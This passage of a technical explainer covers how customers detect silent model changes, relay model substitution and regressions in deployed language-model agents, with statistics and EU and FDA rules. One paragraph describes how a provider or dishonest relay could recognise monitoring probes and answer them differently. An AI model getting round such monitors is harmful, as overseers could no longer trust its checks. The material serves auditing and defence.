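Here |X − Y| is the ordinary distance between two embeddings. If the old replies all lie at one point and the new ones at another point one unit away, the energy distance is 2. If both sets are split evenly between the two points, it is 2 × ½ − ½ − ½, or 0.

The system adds up the distances over all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It compares every new check with the same baseline and accumulates the evidence with e-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest check the new baseline. A fixed baseline helps detect gradual drift because small differences from the original add up, while the difference between adjacent days might never be large enough to detect. However, if the baseline happened to be unusual, every later check would look suspicious, so the calculation has to account for dependence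 between checks.

In tests on a locally hosted model, the system detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantisation at the next check. Only the small temperature change mentioned earlier took longer to detect. In real use, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

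In November 2025, nearly every check of the open-weight model Kimi-K2 at DeepInfra indicated a change, but none did at Moonshot, the model's creator. DeepInfra may have changed the model several times a day, or it may have spread requests across machines that behave differently. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such routing makes it hard to distinguish a change from constant instability.

The access that each method needs rules some of them out for the newest models.

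| Method | What the API must offer | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Sampled text | About 250 per test |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 an hour |
| Near-ties | A temperature at or near zero, and a visible first token | 15 per check |
| Embedded responses | Sampled text | 800 per check |

When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on the intermediary OpenRouter, only 23% returned log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra returns none and accepts no custom temperature, so neither of the two cheapest methods works on it as designed. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which also rules out sampling nearly tied tokens at a temperature close to zero. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because the model may generate hundreds of tokens before the first visible one. For models with these restrictions, a customer has to rely on methods that use ordinary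 sampled text, which usually need more requests.

### Relays and resellers

Some customers reach a model through a relay, a company that forwards their requests to a provider. These customers cannot see which model answers, so a relay can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. To check for this, the tester takes her reference sample from the official API.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, with LLMmap, a program that sends fixed questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell. At two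 services, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, LLMmap wrongly reported a mismatch 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 results should be a false mismatch, so most of the 11 reported mismatches are probably real. In four of them, though, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 when the customer had asked for GPT-5-mini. A relay would not save money that way, so a classification error or a routing mistake seems more likely than fraud.

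A match also does not show that a service behaves like the official one. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% on Google's own API. The cause is unknown. In the same validation, model equality testing missed 18.7% of substitutions, so passing that test does not prove that a service is running the right model.

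In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper audit based on trivial choices. When asked to pick a random number, letter or colour, models give some answers more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 recorded answers per question from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question.

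The audit combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest, so that one question can reveal a change even if the other four are uninformative. If one p-value is 0.001 and the others are 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. In their cost analysis, which covered four claimed models, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

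A relay might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the official model picks the number 7 in 60% of replies and the substitute in 20%. If a share s of requests goes to the substitute, the relay's rate is 0.6 − 0.4s. A rate of 52% would suggest that s is 20%. But with 50 replies, the standard error of s is about 18 percentage points, so the auditor could not rule out that every request went to the official model. Estimating a small share takes many more requests or several questions that the two models answer very differently.

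Miao and colleagues also found that a relay serving the right model could fail the audit if it changed the system prompt or sampling settings. The customer may still want to know, since the replies are not those of the official service, but she should not accuse the relay of swapping the model.

### False alarms and missed changes

A test at the 5% level, run hourly on 189 unchanged endpoints, would produce about 227 false alarms a day, which is too many for constant use. Numerical noise can add more. Replies sent at the same time may share the same server load, and therefore similar noise, but a permutation test treats them as interchangeable with replies from other times. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect.

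To choose a threshold, the developer can adapt the null test from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares a model with itself. She can compare many pairs of ordinary days to see how often her test raises an alarm, though she cannot be certain that the provider changed nothing between the two days in each pair.

Even a correct alarm may concern a harmless change. With enough samples, a test can detect differences too small for any customer to notice. Log-probability tracking also detected a change at the provider Chutes in which the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits or displays text. The size of the distance doesn't reliably indicate harm either. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two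 endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy.

The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous for the shop. A change might make the agent more likely to treat "just give me my money back" as consent while barely changing its response to the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues argue that most real changes affect the whole model and therefore its first token, but a provider could, as they point out, shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, without changing how replies begin.

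Small checks are also likely to miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, a check of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server.

Probes can miss harm even when they cover the right subject. The disposition study fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about matters such as self-interest and human oversight. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. A shop that tested the model with reasoning on but used it with reasoning off could have missed the change. The experiment used deliberate fine-tuning on small open models, so it does not show how often this happens in commercial updates.

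A provider or relay could also recognise the probes. If a monitor sends "x" every hour, the provider could replay a stored answer, and a dishonest relay could send the five familiar questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues point out that such tricks could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if discovered. The shop's developer can make her probes harder to recognise by including stored customer conversations with personal details removed. These cost more to run but resemble the traffic she cares about.

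### What to do after an alarm

Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. At 3 cents a trial, the shop's 598-trial test of the refund rule costs about $18, or more than $6,500 a year if the developer runs it daily. If a detector costs a few dollars a year, she can instead check the endpoint every hour and run the full test when something seems to have changed.

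A false alarm then costs the shop about $18, while a missed change could cause many unconfirmed refunds. She can therefore accept more false alarms than researchers who publish claims about named providers. After an alarm, she should collect a fresh sample to rule out many chance results, then rerun the refund test, which is the only test that measures the violation rate. She should also run the refund test regularly even without an alarm, because the detector may have missed the change that matters.

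## Regression testing with sampled outputs

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works after it. In ordinary software, the developer keeps a suite of inputs with their expected outputs, reruns it whenever she changes the program, and stops the release if any test fails. She can do this because each input has one right output, a test that passes once will pass again on the same program, she knows when the program has changed, and she can keep the old version if the new one is worse.

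The shop's developer can't rely on any of this. Her agent can ask for confirmation in many acceptable ways, so she has to check a constraint instead of comparing texts. If the constraint is vague, the checker may reject a reasonable choice by the agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their desktop task instructions to state the checker's requirements, and the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%.

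Verdicts also vary from run to run. Suppose the agent handles each of 50 test tasks correctly 95% of the time. If a single failure blocks the release, an unchanged agent will be blocked 92% of the time. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem, even for testers who run the model themselves, because an agent can behave differently without sampling. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used greedy decoding with batch-invariant kernels, one open model reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks than with sampling, and another model solved a net 20 more.

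The provider may also change the model behind an alias without telling the shop, and will eventually retire any snapshot the shop has pinned.

### What updates did to a toxicity classifier

Ma and colleagues measured how well fixed prompts label text as toxic or non-toxic when the model behind them changes. They used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and four prompts: a plain instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of toxicity, and a plain instruction with two worked examples. They tested each combination on 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 discussions from GitHub, at a temperature of zero.

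The study counted every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update, which gives ten updates and 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than 5 percentage points. However, the ten updates include jumps over several models, such as the one from the oldest to the newest. For moves from one model to the next, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons (50%).

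The effect of a version change depended on the task and the prompt. Moving from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised every prompt's accuracy on the comments, by about 12 points on average, and lowered every prompt's accuracy on the GitHub discussions, by about 17. When OpenAI moved `gpt-3.5-turbo` from its March 2023 snapshot to its June one, the plain instruction lost 9.6 points on the comments, while the prompt with worked examples gained 4.1. (The study's text gives the gain as 5.1, but its table shows a rise from 73.3% to 77.4%.) A developer using the alias with either prompt would have seen its accuracy shift without changing anything.

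Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have been 95.9% accurate, more accurate than every model and prompt in the study. Accuracy on the comments therefore mostly reflects how rarely a model called a harmless comment toxic, although Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1, which also penalises missed toxic comments. In the GitHub set, one percentage point is fewer than two discussions, so chance could explain the smaller changes there.

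Ma and colleagues propose three changes to regression testing. The first is to test groups of similar inputs, called slices, and to fail a slice only when its score drops by more than a set threshold. Single predictions change too often to be useful tests, and an overall average hides which inputs got worse. In the GitHub set, 90% of the predictions that went from right to wrong were for toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Errors were also more common where the toxicity was severe, political or aimed at code, but those slices contained only about 16 to 40 discussions each. The second change is to record the prompt version along with the model version, and the third is to use statistical tests that allow for random outputs.

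### Better on average, worse on a required behaviour

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the shop tests two versions on the same 1,000 customer requests, 50 of which contain the demand "just give me my money back".

| Requests | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary requests | 855 (90%) | 915 (96%) |
| 50 demands for money back | 45 (90%) | 15 (30%) |
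| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 930 (93%) |

The average has risen by 3 points, but the new version refunds most of the demanding customers before they have confirmed an amount, and at least 30 of those 50 requests are negative flips. As with GPT-4's medical exam, the average does not show how many answers are newly wrong.

Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of all predictions went from right to wrong in an update. One update raised the detailed prompt's accuracy on the comments by 7.7 points but made 1.8% of the previously correct predictions wrong (about 15 comments).

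Later work has found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied six model families that judged whether search results were relevant. New versions often scored higher overall but got wrong some judgments that earlier versions had got right. Major overhauls caused severe losses of this kind, while the losses from smaller refinements declined over time. The losses also depended on the prompt, as in the toxicity study, and one of the two prompts led to far more of them than the other in nearly every family.

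Returning to an older model can lose more correct judgments than upgrading. With the more stable prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of correct judgments, and moving back lost 21.8%. If both figures are shares of what the starting model got right, Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct judgments than Llama 3 overall, despite missing some that Llama 3 got right. A team that plans to fall back on an older model in an emergency should therefore test that move too.

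Developers would need many fewer trials if they could predict which cases will flip. Testing only the cases on which the model was already undecided would miss many flips, since Ma and colleagues found that in 63.8% of negative flips the model had given the same answer in all 20 samples. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals available when the model answers, across three families of tasks, and found none that predicted regressions across all of them.

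Sampling alone also produces negative flips. An unchanged agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will fail about 10% of the tasks it passed in the previous run. *No Universal Signal* avoids these flips by using greedy decoding. A developer who cannot use greedy decoding should count the negative flips between two runs of the old version and subtract them from the count between the old and new versions, as when measuring drift.

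The same effect distorts test suites whose tasks were selected using past results. If the developer keeps only tasks that the old version passed once, a rerun will tend to score lower, even with the old version. If she keeps only tasks that it failed, any new version will tend to look like an improvement. To compare the versions fairly, she needs to run new trials of both.

### When a new version passes

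Suppose the old version completes 276 of 300 refund conversations correctly (92%) and the new one 270 of 300 (90%). A standard test finds no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.39. The new version could still be worse, since these results would be unsurprising even if its true success rate had fallen by 5 points. With only 20 trials of each version, the test would usually miss even a large fall, so a developer who treated "not significant" as a pass could approve a much worse version simply by running fewer trials.

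A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest fall she is willing to accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a larger one. If p̂ₒ and p̂ₙ are the observed success rates in n independent trials of each version, the limits for the true fall are approximately

(p̂ₒ − p̂ₙ) ± 1.645 √( p̂ₒ(1 − p̂ₒ)/n + p̂ₙ(1 − p̂ₙ)/n )

The version passes if the upper limit is below the margin and fails if the lower limit is above it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. A version whose success rate has fallen by exactly the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. The following verdicts use a margin of 4 points.

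| Old version | New version | Limits for the fall, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 of 300 | 270 of 300 | −1.8 to 5.8 | inconclusive |
| 2,760 of 3,000 | 2,700 of 3,000 | 0.8 to 3.2 | pass |
| 276 of 300 | 249 of 300 | 4.6 to 13.4 | fail |

With 3,000 trials, the fall is statistically significant, but the new version passes because the developer has good evidence that the fall is acceptably small. With 300 trials and the same percentages, the fall is not significant, but the version does not pass because she lacks that evidence. She can then run more trials, if she planned for that in advance, or ask a person to decide.

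The margin should depend on how much harm the extra failures would do, and the developer should set it before she sees any results. She should also compare every new version with the same baseline. If each of five successive versions may be 4 points worse than the one before, the agent can lose 20 points without failing a test. The refund rule already has an absolute limit of 0.5% violations, which the new version must meet however often the old one broke the rule. The margin is for requirements without such a limit, where the shop wants service to stay about as good as it was.

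### AgentAssay's verdicts and evidence

*AgentAssay* includes the inconclusive verdict in a complete testing tool. When the requirement is a minimum success rate, Bhardwaj passes an agent if the whole confidence interval is at or above the minimum, fails it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. In his example, the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. The interval's lower limit is 79% after 50 trials and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials the lower limit just exceeds 85%, and the agent passes.

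Bhardwaj uses a different rule to compare two versions. The new version fails if the fall is significant and at least as large as a chosen size δ. It passes if the fall is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a fall of δ. Because of the power condition, a version that had really fallen by δ would pass at most 10% of the time if the power were 90%.

But the rule handles small, real changes badly. In the 3,000-trial comparison above, the 2-point fall is significant but smaller than 4 points, so the verdict would be inconclusive. If the true fall is 2 points, more trials would never change that verdict to a pass. Bhardwaj's claim that a version which has fallen by exactly δ will fail the test at least 90% of the time can't be right, because the observed fall will be smaller than δ in about half of such tests, and most of those would be inconclusive.

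The tool then deploys the agent if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's tools and behaviour, blocks it if any scenario fails, and otherwise refers the decision to a person. With a large suite, a person would have to decide often. If each of 50 scenarios independently had a 5% chance of an inconclusive verdict, 92% of releases would have at least one.

Bhardwaj also proposes making more use of each trial by summarising it in a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent called each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. He reports that this test had a detection power of 86%, while pass-or-fail testing had none.

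This does not show that fingerprints are better at finding regressions, because every model in that experiment passed every trial. The success rate never fell, and the fingerprints detected other differences in behaviour, which makes them more like the change detectors of the previous section. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

Bhardwaj's headline saving of 100% has a similar weakness. It comes from analysing stored records instead of running the agent, but a new version has no stored records. He acknowledges that stored records can replace only the baseline trials. He built the tool, wrote the scenarios and ran the tests himself, so the evidence for *AgentAssay* is also not independent.

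One of his proposals, mutation testing, is easy to adopt without the tool. The developer breaks the agent on purpose and checks whether the suite fails. The shop's developer could delete the instruction to ask before refunding, or remove the tool that passes a case to a human. If the suite still passes, it does not test the behaviour she thought it did.

### Contracts, risk categories and compatibility gates

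*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) treats a model update as a change in a supplier's product that the customer must accept or refuse. Its procedure starts with a contract that states the required behaviour and its thresholds. The customer sorts the test prompts into categories by what could go wrong, runs each prompt several times and scores each category separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and triggers a review if any category misses its threshold.

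In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data 100% of the time and never write insecure code. With separate scores, a gain in one category can't hide a loss in another, as it did with the shop's 50 demanding customers. Like the shop's "never", the last two requirements can't be tested until someone sets a maximum failure rate and a confidence level for each.

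Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, entering each prompt by hand three to five times on the chat website. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, while output for tasks that required structured data varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields. Some comparisons were between small and large models, which differ more than successive versions of one product usually do.

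They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. Sampling could easily explain this, because a model that fails such a test in one run out of five will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

The trial shows that a small team can carry out the procedure and that category scores can reveal differences. It does not show whether the gate makes good release decisions, because the thresholds were intuitive, as Chishti and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody compared the gate's decisions with what happened in real use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar design, with a fixed suite of important workflows and past failures. The developer reruns the suite whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the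 underlying documents change, and looks for broken constraints instead of changed wording. *ReCatcher* (2025) applies regression tests to code-writing models after fine-tuning, after merging two models and after a new release.

A gate can only block an update that the API customer controls. When a provider points an alias to a new version, the shop's customers may be getting replies from that version before the first test runs. The shop can then change its prompt, switch to another model or pass refund requests to staff, but it can't refuse the update.

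### When the checker changes

When a language model is used to check an agent's replies, the checker can change as well as the agent. If the average score falls, the agent may have become worse or the checker may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchors, a fixed set of replies that people have already scored. The checker scores these replies again at regular intervals. Changes to the agent can't affect them, so a lasting change in the gap between the checker's scores and the human scores must come from the checker.

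Li tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, on two public collections of about 1,500 items each, one of assistants' replies and one of summaries. Li then either replaced the checker with Gemini 3.5 Flash or told the original model to score more strictly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replacement raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The stricter instructions lowered the overall score for summaries by 0.23, and only 26% of summaries kept the same score as before. A team that missed such a change could reject an agent that still worked properly.

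The method runs two sequential tests, one on the agent's scores and one on the anchors. It attributes the change to the checker if the anchors raise an alarm before the agent's scores do, or within a waiting period of a set number of items afterwards. With 200 anchors, one rescored after every five new items, the method detected the replacement model in all 60 runs on the assistants' replies and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With the stricter instructions and the longest waiting period, it attributed the change to the checker in 110 of 120 runs on the replies and in every run on the summaries.

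If there are too few anchors, the method can attribute a change in the checker to the agent, which can be worse than missing the change. With 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs with a simulated checker change, because the agent's scores triggered an alarm first. Li also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score. When nothing had changed, this gave false alarms in 75% of runs on the assistants' replies.

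Li, the only author, staged both changes, so the results do not show how often commercial checkers drift or by how much. If the agent and the checker change together, the method by design reports only the checker's change, so a real regression in the agent may go unreported. The anchors also have to resemble current replies, because a checker might judge the old anchors as before but misjudge a style that only the new agent uses.

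Grading stored replies again can settle many of these cases. Suppose the checker passed 92% of the old version's replies in September and passes 85% of the new version's in October. The developer runs the October checker on the stored September replies, and it passes 86% of them. Those replies have not changed, so 6 of the 7 points come from the change in the checker, and by the October standard the agent has lost only 1 point. She still needs human labels to tell which standard is right. It is safer to grade the old and new replies together on the same day, in random order and without showing the checker which version wrote them.

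Liu, whose GPT-4o judge gave contradictory results in May and June, recommends using judges from at least two model families and remeasuring their behaviour every month. If only one of two judges becomes stricter about the same replies, the agent is probably not the cause.

### Old prompts and stale suites

Developers usually adjust a prompt until it works well with the current model, which puts any new model at a disadvantage. In the toxicity study, the detailed prompt was the best of the four on the comments for each of the first four models. With the fifth, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 73.3%, while the prompt with worked examples scored 82.0%. Switching to that prompt would have recovered 8.7 of the 19.5 lost points.

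Whether to adjust the prompt before the test depends on the decision. If an alias is about to move to a new model and the shop will leave its prompt alone, it should test the old prompt with the new model, because that is what customers will get. If the shop is choosing a replacement for a retiring snapshot, it should first adjust the prompt for each candidate, using separate tasks as before. Otherwise it may choose a model just because it suits the old prompt.

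The suite also goes out of date as customers ask about new products and the refund policy changes. The developer can keep part of the suite fixed to track scores over time, and regularly replace the rest with tasks taken from recent complaints. Earlier scores don't cover the new tasks, so she has to run both model versions on them while the old version is still available.

### Running both versions before retirement

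When a provider announces that it will retire a version, the developer has limited time to collect replies from it. If she stops at 300 trials with a success rate of 92%, the uncertainty in that rate alone is about 2.6 points at the confidence level used above. She could not then reliably establish a margin of 2 points, however many trials of the new version she ran. She should therefore collect and store more old trials than she expects to need, including the tool commands and results.

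She can run the same tasks on both versions, alternating between them, so that changes in server load or the provider's settings affect both about equally. She can also send copies of real requests to the new version while customers see only the old version's replies, as long as her code blocks the new version's refund commands. This second method works for only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to the old version's reply and may not make sense as a response to the new version's.

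To test whole conversations, she needs simulated customers or a small share of real ones. If the shop gives the new version 5% of its thousand daily conversations, it will take 12 days to collect the 598 conversations that the refund test requires. But if the new version breaks the rule in 5% of conversations, customers will receive about 30 unconfirmed refunds in that time. She should start with simulated customers, and have a member of staff approve each refund during the live trial.

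## Re-certifying a model that keeps changing

Suppose the shop's agent passed its refund test in September on version A of the model, and the provider releases version B in October. The developer would like to avoid rerunning the whole test. She could argue that B meets the constraint because A met it and B does not differ from A in any way that matters to the constraint. Engineers reason like this when they replace one part of a machine and keep the test results for the rest.

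For a violation rate, the argument needs a margin. If the rate was v₁ under version A and the change raised it by at most δ, the new rate v₂ satisfies

v₂ ≤ v₁ + δ

The developer's 598 clean trials show that A's rate is at most 0.5%, which is exactly the shop's limit and leaves no room for an increase. To allow for an increase of 0.1 percentage points, she would need to show that A's rate is at most 0.4%, which takes 748 clean trials. Either premise could also be wrong. If each holds with 95% confidence, the conclusion holds with only 90%. She could keep 95% confidence in the conclusion by requiring 97.5% for each premise, but she would then need 921 clean trials of A.

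Measuring δ directly would take more work than testing B from scratch, which requires 598 trials with no violations. If both versions break the rule in 0.2% of conversations, the developer needs about 25,000 trials of each for an 80% chance of showing that B's rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher. Old evidence therefore saves work only if she has some other reason to believe that nothing relevant has changed.

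### Reasons to believe that nothing relevant changed

A provider's list of changes helps most when it names a change to something the constraint does not depend on. For example, when OpenAI fixed its image-handling bug in September 2026, a shop had good reason to keep its old test results if its customers sent only text, but not if they attached photographs. Similarly, if the shop's own code blocks every refund until the customer presses a button, the test results for that code remain valid when the model version changes.

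Chishti and colleagues point out that release notes describe general improvements and do not address a customer's particular requirements for formatting, error handling or business logic. A developer who reads that a model "follows instructions better" cannot tell whether it will issue refunds too early more or less often. Release notes may also be incomplete, so the absence of an entry is weak evidence that nothing changed.

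A change detector could in principle support a much broader claim. Let d be the total variation distance between the two versions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of conversations. The conversations that break the refund rule form one such set, so δ can't exceed d. If d were known to be tiny, all the shop's old results would carry over almost unchanged.

The absence of an alarm is good evidence against a large change, but it does not show that d is tiny. Suppose version B behaves like A in 99% of conversations and refunds without asking in the other 1%, in words that A never used. The violation rate rises by about a percentage point, which is twice the shop's limit. If a test compares 250 replies from each version, B's replies will contain 2.5 such refunds on average. The test needs at least five to raise an alarm at the 5% level, so it would detect the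 change only about one time in nine, even if it were designed to look for these refunds.

Partial retesting is common for physical products. Under the European Commission's guide to product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect (cited in Schnurr, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2026). For example, a kettle with a new handle does not need its heating element retested. Unaffected aspects of a new language model are much harder to identify, because the same weights produce every reply.

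The developer could still run a short test of version B and combine it with her old results. From 100 clean trials alone, she can conclude only that B's rate is at most 3%. To lower that limit to 0.5%, she would have to count each of the 598 old trials as 83% of a new one (100 + 0.83 × 598 ≈ 598). The 83% is her assumption about how relevant the old version's behaviour still is, and 100 clean trials are too few to justify it. A short retest can reveal a bad failure, but most of the support for the 0.5% claim would come from that assumption.

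### When to test again

When to retest depends on what a test costs and what happens while an untested version is in service. Suppose the model changes four times a year at equal intervals, and one new version in ten raises the shop's violation rate to 5%. With a thousand conversations a day, such a version makes 50 unconfirmed refunds a day, so an untested version makes an average of five a day. Suppose also that a detector catches four changes in five after one day and gives two false alarms a year, that scheduled tests fall at random points between changes, and that the shop withdraws a version as soon as it fails. The results below ignore the time a test takes.

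| When the shop runs the full test | Tests a year | Days a year on an untested version | Extra unconfirmed refunds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each change reaches customers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After a detected change | about 5 | 76 | 380 |
| After a detected change and every quarter | about 9 | 40 | 200 |
| Every month | 12 | 61 | 300 |
| Every quarter | 4 | 183 | 910 |
| Every year | 1 | 319 | 1,600 |

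Testing before each change is the best option, but it requires advance notice or a pinned snapshot. Without either, when to test depends mostly on the price of testing. At 3 cents a trial, monthly testing costs about $215 a year, so the shop might as well test weekly. At $15 a trial, monthly testing costs about $108,000 a year, while testing after detected changes costs about $47,000 and leaves customers only slightly more exposed.

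The shop could also approve a range of changes in advance. If it decides that two of the four yearly changes are harmless, such as a move to a faster serving stack, it needs only two full tests but spends half the year on versions it has not fully tested. If those changes are as risky as the others, this leads to about 910 extra refunds, the same as with quarterly tests. If they are a tenth as risky, the figure falls to about 90. Skipping the tests is therefore worthwhile only if the shop can tell in advance which kinds of change are harmless.

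Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits. If a model changes four times a year, an auditor who tests its behaviour will see only one version, which on average will be replaced six or seven weeks later. An audit can instead examine whether the company tests each change and acts on the results. That finding can remain valid after the model changes, because a new version does not by itself change the company's procedures.

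The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models combines scheduled updates with updates prompted by changes. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for accepting its systemic risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed its capabilities. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and concern dangers such as large cyberattacks, so the shop could not use them to check how a model handles refunds.

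### Which changes count in law

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new conformity assessment of a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and some medical devices. The maker must complete the first assessment before selling the system, to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. (The Act calls the maker the "provider", but here that word means only the company that serves the model.)

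Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the maker assessed it.

It is unclear how much the maker has to know before a change counts as affecting compliance. If the change must actually have affected compliance, the maker has to test the system to find out whether it needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, sets a lower threshold. Under it, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for example a new operating system. Almost any new model version would meet that threshold. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not override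 its articles. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification.

Schnurr argues for a narrow reading, under which routine updates would normally need no new assessment. He fears that companies would otherwise avoid improving their systems. Because many small updates can add up to a large change, he suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing their combined effect. His paper appeared in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, although the paper states that the views are his own. Periodic reassessment is a good idea under either reading, for the same reason that the shop compares every new version with one fixed baseline.

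For most of the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the maker carries out the assessment without an outside body. So the maker, which would pay for a new assessment, is also the first to decide whether a change is substantial.

The Act lets makers plan for some changes. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires a detailed description of them. This exemption does not obviously cover replacing one frozen model with another, but Article 3(23) separately excludes any change that the maker foresaw or planned from its definition of a substantial change. Schnurr observes that makers can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment. A maker that wrote "we may switch to any later model" would have foreseen every update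 without learning anything about its effects. A credible plan would have to name the tests that each new model must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a plan of this kind in its guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises these changes as part of the first marketing application, so the manufacturer does not have to submit a new one later.

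Suppose a device summarises patients' records, and its plan allows a new model snapshot only if the summaries leave out a recorded allergy at most once in 1,000 records. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs 2,995 trials without an omission. It must repeat this testing for each new snapshot, even though the plan means it doesn't have to submit a new application each time. This example leaves open whether the FDA would authorise such a plan for a general-purpose model.

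Even a change that follows an approved plan can affect another system that hasn't changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old scores, so its alarms may become less reliable. The combined risk of the two systems may therefore change even if neither has undergone a substantial modification.

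These EU duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives makers a reason to release systems before the rules start and to delay significant redesigns. It also raises the question of whether a model provider's unannounced update changes the design of a product built on that model.

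### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

In one of Schnurr's cases, a company builds a recruiting tool that sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose model through an API and returns a ranked shortlist. Under the Act, the company becomes the maker of a high-risk system, although it trained no model. Now suppose the tool uses an alias and the model provider changes the model behind it without notice. The tool used to shortlist 20% of applicants from each of two groups, but now shortlists 20% of one group and 17% of the other, although the applicants are equally qualified.

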